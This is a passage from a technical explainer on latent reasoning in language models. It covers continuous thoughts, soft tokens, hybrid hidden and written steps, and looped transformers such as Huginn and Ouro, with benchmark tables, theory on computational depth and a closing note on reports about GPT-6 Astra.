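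Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison doesn't prove that written chains need so many steps. Amiri and colleagues proved a minimum number of steps for a similar problem, but for a transformer whose attention heads each read a single position. The superposition construction relies on a head that reads many links at once. The construction also gives every node its own direction, so the hidden state must widen as the number of possible nodes grows.

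To test whether a model learns this solution through training, Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA problems with three or four links. It was nearly perfect when it used continuous thoughts. It got about 75% right with a written chain or a direct answer, where guessing would give 50%, and even a 12-layer model with a written chain reached only 83%. The continuous thoughts were more similar to the embeddings of reachable nodes than to those of unreachable ones, and most similar to those of nodes at the edge of the search, especially nodes on the correct path.

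The model kept the alternatives even though it had seen only correct paths in training. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation based on a simplified version of the model. How strongly a thought favours links from the nodes it contains stays bounded during training, which keeps the model from committing to one branch too early.

### Whether the search explains the answers

A pattern in the hidden states may have no effect on the answer. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* by comparing Coconut and CODI with similar models that lacked the mechanism supposed to produce the pattern. They trained GPT-2 separately on ProsQA and GSM8K. One comparison model followed Coconut's training stages but used learned pause tokens instead of continuous thoughts. Another kept the continuous thoughts but mixed up the stages, drawing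 a different one 30% of the time.

On ProsQA, Coconut put more probability on nodes that led to the target as the number of thoughts increased, as expected if it were searching. But the model with pause tokens showed the same pattern, although it never fed a hidden state back, and the model with mixed stages did feed states back but showed the reverse pattern. The pattern therefore seems to come from the training schedule. Researchers had also claimed that CODI's thoughts contain the intermediate results of a calculation, but the pause-token model contained such results more often than CODI did.

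Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts when testing the trained models. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | ProsQA, with thoughts | ProsQA, without | GSM8K, with thoughts | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

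Coconut did not need its thoughts on ProsQA, where the evidence of a search looked strongest, but removing them on GSM8K sharply reduced its accuracy. The mixed-stage model improved without them, reaching 39.1%, close to the 41.9% of a model trained on written chains. It may have improved because it had continued training on the early stages and could go back to writing its steps.

A model may use its thoughts when they are present and reach the answer another way when they are missing. To check for this, the researchers ran a model on two questions with different answers and copied hidden states from the first run into the second. If a copied state shifts the output towards the first answer, the model uses information in that state. On ProsQA, copying the thoughts had almost no effect, while copying the question's hidden states restored most of the first output. On GSM8K, copying all the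 thoughts together had the strongest effect in both Coconut and CODI.

The changes in the thoughts from step to step fit these results. On ProsQA, each of Coconut's thoughts was nearly a copy of the one before, which is hard to reconcile with a search that advances by one link per step. On GSM8K, successive thoughts differed more. Aswal and colleagues nevertheless reject a simple division into used and unused thoughts, because some of Coconut's ProsQA answers also changed when they greatly amplified the directions to which the model's loss was most sensitive.

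These findings don't refute the superposition proof, which shows what suitable weights could do. They also concern a 12-layer model, which can apparently solve ProsQA in one pass after the right training. A two-layer model has far fewer layers in which to do this, so it may depend on the search. Zhu and colleagues compared their two-layer model with written chains and direct answers, but comparing it with a two-layer model that uses pause tokens and the same training stages would test this better.

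### Soft tokens

Another way to avoid committing to one word is to feed back a weighted mixture of words. If p(i) is the probability of token i and e(i) its embedding, the next input is

c = Σ_i p(i) e(i)

If the model gives "add" a probability of 60% and "subtract" 40%, the soft token is 0.6 times the first embedding plus 0.4 times the second. Unlike a Coconut thought, which can be any vector the top layer produces, a soft token is always a weighted average of the model's existing token embeddings. Standard models can therefore process soft tokens without further training, as *SofT-GRPO* (2025) points out, but unfamiliar mixtures can make their reasoning deteriorate or repeat itself.

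A model that can process a mixture may still follow only one branch. The first work on soft tokens reported gains without any training. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) report in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* that a re-examination found the basic method often did worse than ordinary sampling, because models mostly followed the most probable word in the mixture. Butt and colleagues also didn't find the earlier gains when they tried soft tokens on models trained with ordinary ones.

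### Reinforcement learning without sampled words

Training might teach a model to make better use of such inputs, but RLVR needs varied chains to compare and token probabilities to adjust. With soft tokens and continuous thoughts, the same question always leads to the same vectors, so eight attempts produce eight identical latent chains. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) identifies this lack of randomness as the main obstacle to training soft tokens by trial and error. These vectors also have no entries in the vocabulary, so they have no token probabilities to adjust.

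In principle, developers could compute directly how each vector affects the answer and use that to adjust the weights. But this means keeping track of the whole sequence of passes, which takes a lot of memory. Butt and colleagues say this memory use limited Coconut to six thoughts.

Their own solution is to add random noise to each soft token:

c̃ = c + σ·noise

The noise is Gaussian, so every noisy vector has a probability density, and its logarithm is

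log π(c̃) = −‖c̃ − c‖² / (2σ²) + constant

This provides both of the things that were missing. If the noise moves an input slightly towards "subtract" and the answer is right, training shifts the mixture in that direction. Each step takes barely more compute than an ordinary token, so the researchers could train chains of up to 512 soft tokens.

They trained Llama and Qwen models of 3 and 8 billion parameters with either ordinary or soft tokens, and rewarded correct final answers. The table gives some of the results for Llama. Pass@1 here is the score when the model always chooses the most probable token.

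| Model, training set and test | Measure | Before training | Ordinary tokens | Soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GSM8K, tested on GSM8K | pass@1 | 71.4 | 75.9 | 77.2 |
| | pass@32 | 96.8 | 94.1 | 97.9 |
| 3B, MATH, tested on MATH-500 | pass@1 | 38.0 | 49.1 | 44.5 |
| | pass@32 | 82.0 | 78.7 | 82.2 |
| 8B, GSM8K, tested on MATH-500 | pass@1 | 44.4 | 20.2 | 44.7 |
| | pass@32 | 79.8 | 45.4 | 83.9 |

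Butt and colleagues conclude that soft training matches ordinary training on pass@1 and beats it on pass@32. The pass@32 advantage is less impressive when compared with the scores before training, because soft training mostly preserved the range of problems the model could solve, while ordinary RLVR narrowed it, as Yue and colleagues had also found. This difference was clearest in the 8-billion-parameter model. Training it on easy problems with ordinary tokens badly damaged its performance on harder ones, while soft training left its pass@1 unchanged. On olympiad problems, however, the Qwen model trained on MATH did worse with soft tokens than with ordinary ones on both measures.

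The models trained with soft tokens generally did best when they wrote ordinary tokens at test time. In these experiments, soft tokens were therefore more useful for training models to write a chain of thought than for replacing it.

*Latent Thought Flow* (2026) makes the hidden chain itself random and changes the training goal. Most reinforcement learning tries to maximise the average reward, which favours whichever route scores highest. This method uses a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to sample each hidden route τ in proportion to its reward R:

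P(τ) ∝ R(τ)

If three routes have rewards of 5, 4 and 1, the trained sampler should choose them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, whereas one that only maximised reward would always choose the first. The routes can differ in length, so the model also learns when to stop. Training changes only a small set of added weights and a new output module that produces the thoughts.

Randomness can also come from the starting point. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) compresses written chains into a latent space and trains a model to turn random noise into a thought in that space, so different noise can lead to different thoughts about the same question. The model then writes its answer in the usual way, and a later stage of training uses answers that passed a check.

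### Hidden steps first, written steps afterwards

Hidden steps have done worst on problems that need exact calculation, so several groups combine them with written ones. In *LaTER*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a reasoning model begin with hidden steps and then write out a chain of thought. While writing, the model can attend to the hidden steps through the cache.

Their basic version needs no training. A fixed matrix, calculated from the model's input and output weights, converts each final hidden state into something resembling an embedding. At each hidden step, the system works out which token the model would have written. It switches to text when that token normally ends a passage, or when the entropy of the token probabilities exceeds 7. With natural logarithms, that is the entropy of an even choice among about 1,100 tokens.

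With Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, this raised accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition from 70.0% to 73.3%, while average length fell from 15,730 steps to 10,661, counting hidden steps as well as tokens. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain amounts to one problem. Across three models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and seven benchmarks, accuracy rose in nine cases, fell in nine and stayed the same in three. Length fell in 19 of the 21 cases. The method thus saves computation fairly reliably but doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

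The switching rule also matters. With a fixed number of hidden steps, the 14-billion-parameter model scored at most 63.3% on AIME 2025. Li and colleagues then trained it on 69,000 examples of hidden steps followed by shortened chains, which raised its score to 80.0% with 33% fewer tokens than the original model. A stronger model had written the shortened chains, so part of this gain may come from better training text. Training the same model on those chains without hidden steps would separate the effect of the text from that of the hidden steps.

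### Alternating between hidden and written steps

Agents, which use tools such as a search engine, have to write at least their commands in text. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, trained Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to switch between hidden and written steps as often as they need. The model writes a marker to begin hidden reasoning. A small added network then converts each final hidden state h into the next input:

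next input = h + W₂ σ(W₁ h)

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and σ is a simple non-linear function. Hidden reasoning ends when this vector is closer to the embedding of a closing marker than to that of any other token.

Zou and colleagues apply reinforcement learning without adding noise to the hidden steps. The text before a hidden passage determines its vectors, so all the random choices occur in the text. The probability of a whole attempt is then the product of the probabilities of its written tokens, and the usual algorithm applies. The system records the hidden vectors and replays them unchanged during the update. Training therefore doesn't directly reward better hidden vectors, though it can change them through the shared weights.

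This table compares the 14-billion-parameter agents. WebWalker and Humanity's Last Exam come from the agent tests. ARPO is another reinforcement-learning method, and the agents trained with it or with GRPO use only text.

| Training method | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | WebWalker | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 61.2 | 16.3 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| GRPO | 87.4 | 40.8 | 38.5 | 8.6 |
| ARPO | 87.0 | 42.1 | 40.5 | 10.0 |
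| Hybrid | 88.2 | 43.3 | 49.5 | 16.0 |

In mathematics, the hybrid agent scored only slightly higher than agents that wrote everything out, but its lead was larger on the agent tests. Part of its advantage on GAIA, another agent test, may come from a reward for using both search and Python. The 8-billion-parameter hybrid scored 43.7% with that reward and 38.8% without it, the same as ARPO.

Across the three sizes, the hybrid agents used 36% to 55% fewer tokens than the text agents and ran 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast. A hidden step still needs a pass through every layer and skips only the choice of a word, so most of the speedup must come from taking fewer steps.

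The agents rely on their hidden steps. On MATH-500, replacing these steps with hidden steps from other problems cut the 14-billion-parameter agent's accuracy from 88.2% to 48.6%, and shuffling them cut it to 76.4%. Preventing hidden reasoning reduced accuracy to 78.8%.

Replacing each hidden vector with the embedding of the nearest ordinary token lowered accuracy by only one point, to 87.2%. This undermines the argument that hidden states are useful because they hold far more information than a word. The result is not very surprising, since an early part of training pushed each hidden vector towards the embedding of a word from a written chain of thought. Much of what this system does in latent mode resembles writing a short chain of thought without displaying it.

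### Keeping both the word and the hidden state

A model can also write every token as usual and feed back the hidden state along with it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine the embedding e_t of the latest token with the final hidden state h_{t−1} from which the model sampled it:

next input = W_H h_{t−1} ⊙ σ(W_G e_t)

W_H and W_G are learned matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function σ produces values between 0 and 1, so the token controls how much of each part of the transformed hidden state gets through. Generating a token takes less than 1% more computation than usual.

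Feeding hidden states back as input lets more information return to the first layer than a written token carries, so in principle the model can do more work between words and write fewer of them. It doesn't increase the number of layers a result can pass through over a given number of tokens, because the written token already returns to the first layer.

To keep training parallel, Wang and colleagues run each text through the model more than once. The first pass is ordinary. In the second, each position receives the hidden state that the first pass produced one position earlier, and a third pass repeats this. They start from an ordinary model and introduce the extra passes late in training. In one run, 75% of batches used one pass, 22% used two and 3% used three. Without the three-pass batches, the model became unstable when it fed states back for longer than it had in training.

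The models had a billion parameters and were trained on up to 400 billion tokens. They matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. With hidden states fed back, they also did better on school mathematics and programming than the same weights did without feedback, and they sometimes wrote shorter chains of thought.

The saving in computation is smaller than the saving in data. The mix of passes described above averages 1.28 passes per batch. If that mix applied throughout training, a standard model trained on 1.5 times the data would need only about 1.17 times as many passes in total.

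Other groups are also trying to reduce the computation that training requires. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) adds the transformed hidden state to the token's embedding. It uses either one or two passes for each update, chosen at random, so developers can reduce computation by giving the model less practice with feedback. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, avoid the repeated passes. They calculate a state for every token in advance from an existing model's predictions, and the new model learns to predict the next state as well as the next token. When it generates text, it feeds back its own predicted states.

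All of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones. Coconut and CODI were first tested on models of up to about a billion parameters, and *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced both with 4 billion. Zou and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Coconut model as a baseline, and it scored 61.2% on MATH-500, against 83.8% for a model trained in the same way on written chains. The largest trained hybrids also have 14 billion parameters, and the version of LaTER without training was tested on models of up to 32 billion.

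WeChat AI, the research group of the Chinese messaging service, has tested a related method at 80 and 617 billion parameters and reports gains over matched standard models. The method gives the model extra hidden positions to compute with but doesn't feed its final hidden states back as input, so these results give little evidence about how well continuous thoughts would work at that scale.

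## Running the same layers several times

A model that uses continuous thoughts feeds each one into the first layer at the next position in the text, so it must finish one thought before starting the next, even during training. A looped transformer (or recurrent-depth transformer) instead stays at the same position and runs the hidden states through the same set of layers repeatedly before predicting a token. Each loop processes all the positions of a known text at once, so training can stay parallel.

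Looping also loosens a restriction of ordinary transformers, whose earlier layers cannot use a later layer's result within the same forward pass. A looped model runs those layers again with the result in their input.

Looped models still output ordinary tokens, so they can write a chain of thought like any other model, and the best-known ones do. They run the same layers several times to produce each token.

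### From one repeated layer to a repeated core

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applied a single layer repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. Ordinary transformers failed at tasks as simple as copying a string longer than those in training. The repeated layer did better than they did on a range of algorithmic and language tasks.

The number of repetitions could vary by position, through a method that Alex Graves had proposed in 2016 for older recurrent networks. After each repetition, a small trained function gives every position a halting probability, and a position stops once the sum of its probabilities reaches a threshold. According to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), later versions often dropped this mechanism, before interest in it revived in 2025 and 2026.

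Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced the layout that most later designs follow. Their model, Huginn, has two opening layers P, a core R of four layers that repeats, and two closing layers C. For an input x and r loops, it computes

e = P(x)

s₀ = random noise

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r

p = C(s_r)

where p is the set of probabilities for the next token. With 32 loops, the eight layers give 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer applications.

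On each loop, the core receives the processed input e and the state from the previous loop. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent, which finds the minimum of a function by starting anywhere and repeating a simple step. Each step has to use the data, or the result would depend only on the starting point. The initial state is random for the same reason, to train the model to reach the same final state from any starting point.

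The number of loops also varies randomly during training, so whoever runs the finished model can choose how many to use. It averages about 32, and is usually lower but occasionally much higher. To save memory, training traces errors back through only the last eight loops.

A model can learn to ignore its loops. In the team's first large training run, the hidden states of all the tokens became nearly identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so it predicted text equally well with one loop or 32. In the third, which had different normalisation and a lower learning rate, the model used the loops.

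The trained model can also vary its number of loops without extra training. After each loop, the system compares the next-token probabilities with those from the loop before, and it stops when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them falls below 0.0005. This barely changed the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation (5.56 instead of 5.63). The model used 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics, so the number of loops is a poor guide to how much reasoning a person would think a question needs.

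### What the loops contributed

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. For comparison, the team trained a second model on 180 billion tokens, with the same layers but only one pass through the core. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Training tokens | SciQ (science facts) | ARC Challenge (harder science questions) | HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | GSM8K |
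|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin with one pass | 180 billion | 73.2 | 27.0 | 37.3 | 2.2 |
| Huginn, 32 loops | 180 billion | 80.6 | 29.2 | 48.8 | 10.2 |
| Huginn, 32 loops | 800 billion | 93.5 | 38.2 | 65.2 | 42.1 |
| Huginn, 1 loop | 800 billion | 47.1 | 24.1 | 29.3 | 0.0 |

Geiping and colleagues say that looping helped most on harder tasks. Their GSM8K result supports this, since Huginn's score was nearly five times its twin's. Their other example, ARC Challenge, does not support it, because Huginn led by only two points there but by seven on SciQ, which mostly tests recall.

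Tasks also differ in how many loops they can use. *Looped Transformers*, a later survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), reports HellaSwag accuracy of 58.5% with 8 loops, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32, while output on one graphics card fell from 726 tokens a second to 380 and then 201. Accuracy on GSM8K kept improving with more loops. On ARC Challenge, it levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no examples, but only after about 32 loops when the prompt contained 25 to 50 examples.

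The twin had the same weights and data but far less computation. Training Huginn took nearly as much computation as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, yet on most tests Huginn only about matched the first version of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion. These results may understate what the design can do, because they come from a single academic training run on an untested data mixture. The GSM8K scores in the table also come from prompts with eight worked solutions, so they reflect both looping and writing out steps.

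### What two passes save and what they cost

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, has a simpler design. Its technical report, *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), describes passing the hidden states through the whole stack of layers twice. Raschka explains that the stack has 22 layers, so there are 44 layer applications, and the 23rd reuses the weights of layer 1.

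The layers hold about 3 billion parameters. Each use of a parameter takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The approximate operation counts below exclude the embeddings and the comparison of positions in attention.

| | 22 layers, used once | 22 layers, used twice | 44 different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters to store | 3 billion | 3 billion | 6 billion |
| Operations per token | 6 billion | 12 billion | 12 billion |
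| Sets of cache entries per token | 22 | 44 | 44 |

At two bytes per parameter, looping uses about 6 gigabytes less memory for weights than 44 different layers would. It requires the same amount of computation. The attention cache also stays the same size, because layer 1 receives different hidden states on its second use and so produces different values for later tokens to attend to.

The developers tried making both passes share one cache. This halved the cache size but lost part of the performance gain, so they kept separate caches. Sharing worked better in Huginn, whose loops could reuse just four sets of cache entries in rotation without lowering its MT-Bench score, though one conversation test may not show what the model lost.

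The extra memory and time matter most on small devices, where a model with few weights is also most attractive. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that the second pass effectively doubled the peak memory for attention. Processing the prompt in chunks made room for a context 2.7 times as long on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that in looped models generally, every loop adds to the user's wait and normally needs its own cache entries.

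The wait can be much shorter if each layer repeats immediately. Le and colleagues cite iPhone 13 tests of MobileLLM, a model with 30 layers and 125 million parameters. One run took 15.6 milliseconds with each layer used once, 16.0 with each layer used twice in a row, and 29.0 with 60 different layers. The phone probably spends most of that time fetching weights from memory, and a layer that repeats immediately doesn't need its weights fetched again. Nanbeige goes through all 22 layers before it returns to the first, so it is less likely to benefit.

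Nanbeige's developers settled on two passes because further passes added little, slowed training and made it less stable. Training the looped model from scratch worked much better than converting a finished ordinary model.

Before any fine-tuning, the model scored 92.7% on GSM8K and 63.8% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its unlooped predecessor scored 85.9% and 47.6%, respectively. The developers had also enlarged and improved the training data, so these scores don't show how much the second pass contributed. The final version has a thinking mode in which it writes a chain of thought, and part of its reinforcement learning was meant to keep those chains short.

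### Four passes, or a different number for each token

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a pair of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. The larger model runs its 48 layers four times, for 192 layer applications per token. The team started with eight passes, but the training loss kept spiking, so they cut the number to four.

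Ouro has an exit gate, which after pass t gives a probability λ_t of stopping there if the model has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at pass t is

p_t = λ_t (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_{t−1})

and the last pass takes whatever remains. If the first three gates give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the four probabilities are 20%, 40%, 20% and 20%. The model uses the first pass at which the running total reaches a chosen threshold, so a threshold of 70% would select the third.

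If ℓ_t is the loss of the prediction made after pass t, training minimises

Σ_t p_t ℓ_t − β H(p)

where H is the entropy of the stopping probabilities and β sets its weight. Without the entropy term, the gate ends up always choosing the last pass. Later passes predict slightly better, so the gate favours them. They then receive more of the training signal and improve further, which makes the gate favour them even more. In a second stage, the team froze the rest of the model and trained the gate to continue only when another pass would noticeably reduce the loss.

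The gate doesn't save any computation in the released code. Le and colleagues point out that the code always runs all four passes and uses the threshold only to choose which prediction to return.

The table compares the models before they were trained to write long chains of thought. Qwen3 is Alibaba's family of ordinary transformers, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
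|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 67.4 | 71.0 | 78.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 62.5 | 53.5 | 70.3 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.2 | 71.0 | 72.9 | 59.6 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 74.6 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.6 | 77.7 | 83.1 | 62.3 |

Ouro performs comparably to models about three times its size, and it was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, compared with Qwen3's 36 trillion. But four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with more than 5 billion, so running Ouro 1.4B takes at least as much computation as running Qwen3 4B. Ouro's large lead on MATH-500 is probably due in part to the last stage of training, which included worked solutions with written steps.

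Zhu and colleagues then trained versions of Ouro to write long chains of thought. On the AIME 2025 competition, the 2.6-billion-parameter version solved 50.3% of problems, compared with 51.3% for Qwen3 4B and 66.7% for Qwen3 8B. On OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, the same Ouro model scored 76.4%, slightly above Qwen3 8B at 75.3%. Looping had not made written steps unnecessary, and on AIME it did not make up for having fewer parameters.

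Reinforcement learning did not improve Ouro further, partly because standard software for generating text quickly assumes a fixed number of layers. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) had more success by spreading the reward for a correct answer over the predictions of all four passes. With chains limited to 2,048 tokens, this method raised Ouro's MATH-500 score to 86.0%, while a method that trained only the last pass reached 71.6%.

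*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) varies the number of loops from token to token. A small network, the router, uses a token's hidden state to set how many times the shared layers process it. In one version, the router assigns each token one, two or three loops at the start. In another, it scores the tokens at every loop, and only those with the highest scores continue. When the model generates text, later tokens don't exist yet, so the router can't compare the current token's score with theirs and has to predict whether it would have been among the highest.

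Le and colleagues summarise a comparison in which a model with up to two loops per token used about three-quarters as much computation as an ordinary model trained on the same 20 billion tokens, and scored 0.6 points higher in average accuracy. When every token went through both loops, the model used as much computation as the ordinary one and predicted text less well. Choosing which tokens to loop therefore mattered more than repeating the layers. Raschka adds that the ordinary transformer was best at the smallest size tested, 135 million parameters, and that the designs performed very similarly at the largest training budget.

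### Better reasoning, but no more knowledge

A model stores facts in its weights, and looping adds no weights. Zhu and colleagues found that their models could memorise about 2 bits of factual information per parameter, with or without loops. However, looped models did much better on tasks that required combining facts. Raschka describes a similar result from *Beyond Parameters* (2025), in which reusing layers left memorisation almost unchanged but improved performance on multi-step mathematics.

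Two-hop questions suggest why repeating layers might help. In an ordinary model, the second fact may be stored in a layer that has already run by the time the model finds the first. A second pass runs that layer again. Running layers twice helped the small model that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested.

Saunshi and colleagues (2025) tested the trade-off between reasoning and knowledge more directly. They compared an ordinary 24-layer model with a model that used 12 layers twice, training both on 250 billion tokens. The looped model scored 34.3% on mathematical word problems and the ordinary one 29.3%. But the looped model was worse at predicting text: its perplexity was 7.90, against 7.40 for the ordinary model (lower is better). Le and colleagues and later scaling studies both rely on this experiment.

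The advantage in mathematics depended on how the model reached 24 layer applications. A model that ran 8 layers three times scored 0.9 points below the ordinary model, one that ran 6 layers four times scored 0.5 above it, and one that ran 4 layers six times scored 4.5 below it. A model with very few different layers presumably lacks some of the knowledge and skills that word problems also require.

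Geiping and colleagues offer weaker evidence from OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Huginn's score rose from 38.2% to 49.2% when the prompt included a relevant fact. They attribute the gain to Huginn having memorized fewer facts but reasoning better about those in the prompt. But Pythia-12B, an older model without loops, gained 12.6 points when given relevant facts, compared with Huginn's 11.

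### Looping at equal cost

In most of these comparisons, one model has an advantage unrelated to looping. Huginn and Ouro used more computation than ordinary models of their size, while Saunshi and colleagues' looped models had fewer parameters than the model they were compared with. *SMELT* (2026), a study from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and other groups, matches computation per token, total parameters and cache size, each to within a few per cent.

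The match is possible because the models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many feedforward modules, called experts, and sends each token to only eight of them, so adding experts adds parameters with hardly any extra computation.

One of the ordinary models has 12 layers, hidden states of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. Its looped counterpart runs the middle six layers twice, which makes 18 layer applications. To offset the computation added by the extra six, the researchers narrowed the hidden states to 1,056 numbers. This left each expert with fewer parameters, so the researchers raised the number of experts per layer to 288. Changes to the attention heads kept the cache about the same size.

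The researchers trained pairs of models with up to 54 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and fitted a curve of loss against training computation for each design. At 10²⁰ operations, the looped design reached a given loss with 6.8% to 10.0% less computation, depending on the share of experts in use. At 10²¹ operations, it saved 14.7% to 18.0%, though the 95% interval for the 18% figure is wide, running from 8% to 28%. The fitted curves suggest a larger saving at 10²² operations, but some of the intervals at that scale include zero.

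Running the middle layers twice gave a lower loss than running them three or four times, because each further loop required a narrower model. The saving was greatest on program code, at 20.4%, and smallest on web text and knowledge, at just under 15%. On benchmarks, the looped models did better than expected from their lower loss alone. At the largest size, the extra gain was 1.9 points for symbolic problems and only 0.1 for world knowledge, in line with the earlier findings on reasoning and memory.

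The researchers also examined how the second pass differs from the first, looking at the attention head that mattered most in a task of closing nested brackets. On the first pass, this head put 60% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text and 24% on the worked answers in the prompt. On the second pass, the shares were 2% and 85%. The repeat therefore did more than refine the same numbers, since the head focused on the relevant examples only on its second use.

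Looping does worse in models without experts. *SMELT* cites a study by Schwethelm and colleagues, who held computation fixed and found that running a block r times is worth about r^0.46 separate blocks. Two runs are worth 1.4 blocks and four are worth 1.9, so an ordinary model that spends the same computation on different layers performs better. This is probably because the looped model in that comparison has fewer parameters. A mixture of experts can add parameters back with little extra computation, but this gives up the saving in weights that made Nanbeige's design attractive and leaves a moderate saving in training.

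### What extra depth adds in theory

Looping the layers two or four times makes a model deeper, but the depth is still fixed, so its forward pass remains a shallow circuit (TC0). To go beyond that limit, the number of loops has to grow with the input length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that if depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, a transformer can decide everything that a finite-state machine can, and can tell whether a path connects two nodes of a network. Under the usual complexity-theory conjectures, no fixed depth is enough for either.

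In the puzzle of the ball under the cups, for example, the number of rounds needed to merge the moves in pairs grows only logarithmically with the number of moves, and a looped model can use the same layers for every round. Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier construction for written steps needs about one step per move. When they trained transformers on finite-state problems, the depth the models needed closely matched the theory.

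*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) extended the comparison to continuous thoughts and a wider range of problems. It represents a problem as a network of operations, each of which depends on the results of earlier ones. The size of the network is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence of operations that must happen in order.

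The expression (3 + 5) × (2 + 4) + (7 − 1) × (6 − 2) has seven operations, so a chain of thought that writes one result at a time needs seven steps. But its depth is only three, so a looped model can compute 8, 6, 6 and 4 in the first loop, 48 and 24 in the second, and 72 in the third. The number of loops depends on the problem's depth rather than its size, which determines the number of written steps. The looped model must be larger, though, because its hidden states have to hold many intermediate results at once.

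Xu and Sato tested this by training small models. The table gives accuracy in per cent for different numbers of loops and written steps.

| Task | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops | 8 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 rearrangements | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Connectivity in a network | 80.8 | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 100 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 43.7 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.3 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
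| Fewest edits between two strings | 57.3 | 72.9 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

Six loops were also enough for perfect accuracy on the rearrangements, and six is the number of rounds needed to combine 64 items in pairs. But with enough steps, written chains were just as accurate on the rearrangements and slightly better on connectivity and string editing.

Comparing the number of loops with the number of written steps favours the looped model, because each loop recomputes every position while a written step computes only one. Xu and Sato justify the comparison by waiting time, since a chip can process many positions at once but spends much of each written step fetching the cache. Their argument does not apply to electricity use or total computation.

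Written chains have their own theoretical advantage on approximate counting. For example, of the 16 ways to make A, B, C and D true or false, 7 satisfy the formula "(A and B) or (C and not D)". With hundreds of variables, there are too many combinations to check, but random sampling can give a good estimate. A model chooses each written token at random from its probabilities, so it can use a chain to draw samples and keep a tally. Xu and Sato define latent reasoning as involving no random choice until the model outputs part of its answer. They prove that it therefore can't match written chains on some counting problems, assuming that randomness makes certain approximations easier.

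Developers could get around this result by adding randomness to the hidden steps. Butt and colleagues already add noise to soft tokens, and Huginn starts from a random state, although its training encourages it to reach the same outcome from any starting state. The proof shows a benefit of sampling, which written chains happen to include, but not of words themselves.

Saunshi and colleagues proved that m loops can reproduce any m written steps that involve no random choice. Le and colleagues point out that the construction also uses m extra positions in the text, wider hidden states and more attention heads, so any general advantage it gives looped models does not come from the loops alone.

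### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Looped transformers became a public controversy on 1 September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the computational depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim takes this to mean that Astra can do at most about twice as much sequential computation as GPT-4 before it has to write something down. A model with that limit would still need to write out much of its reasoning. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to the statement.

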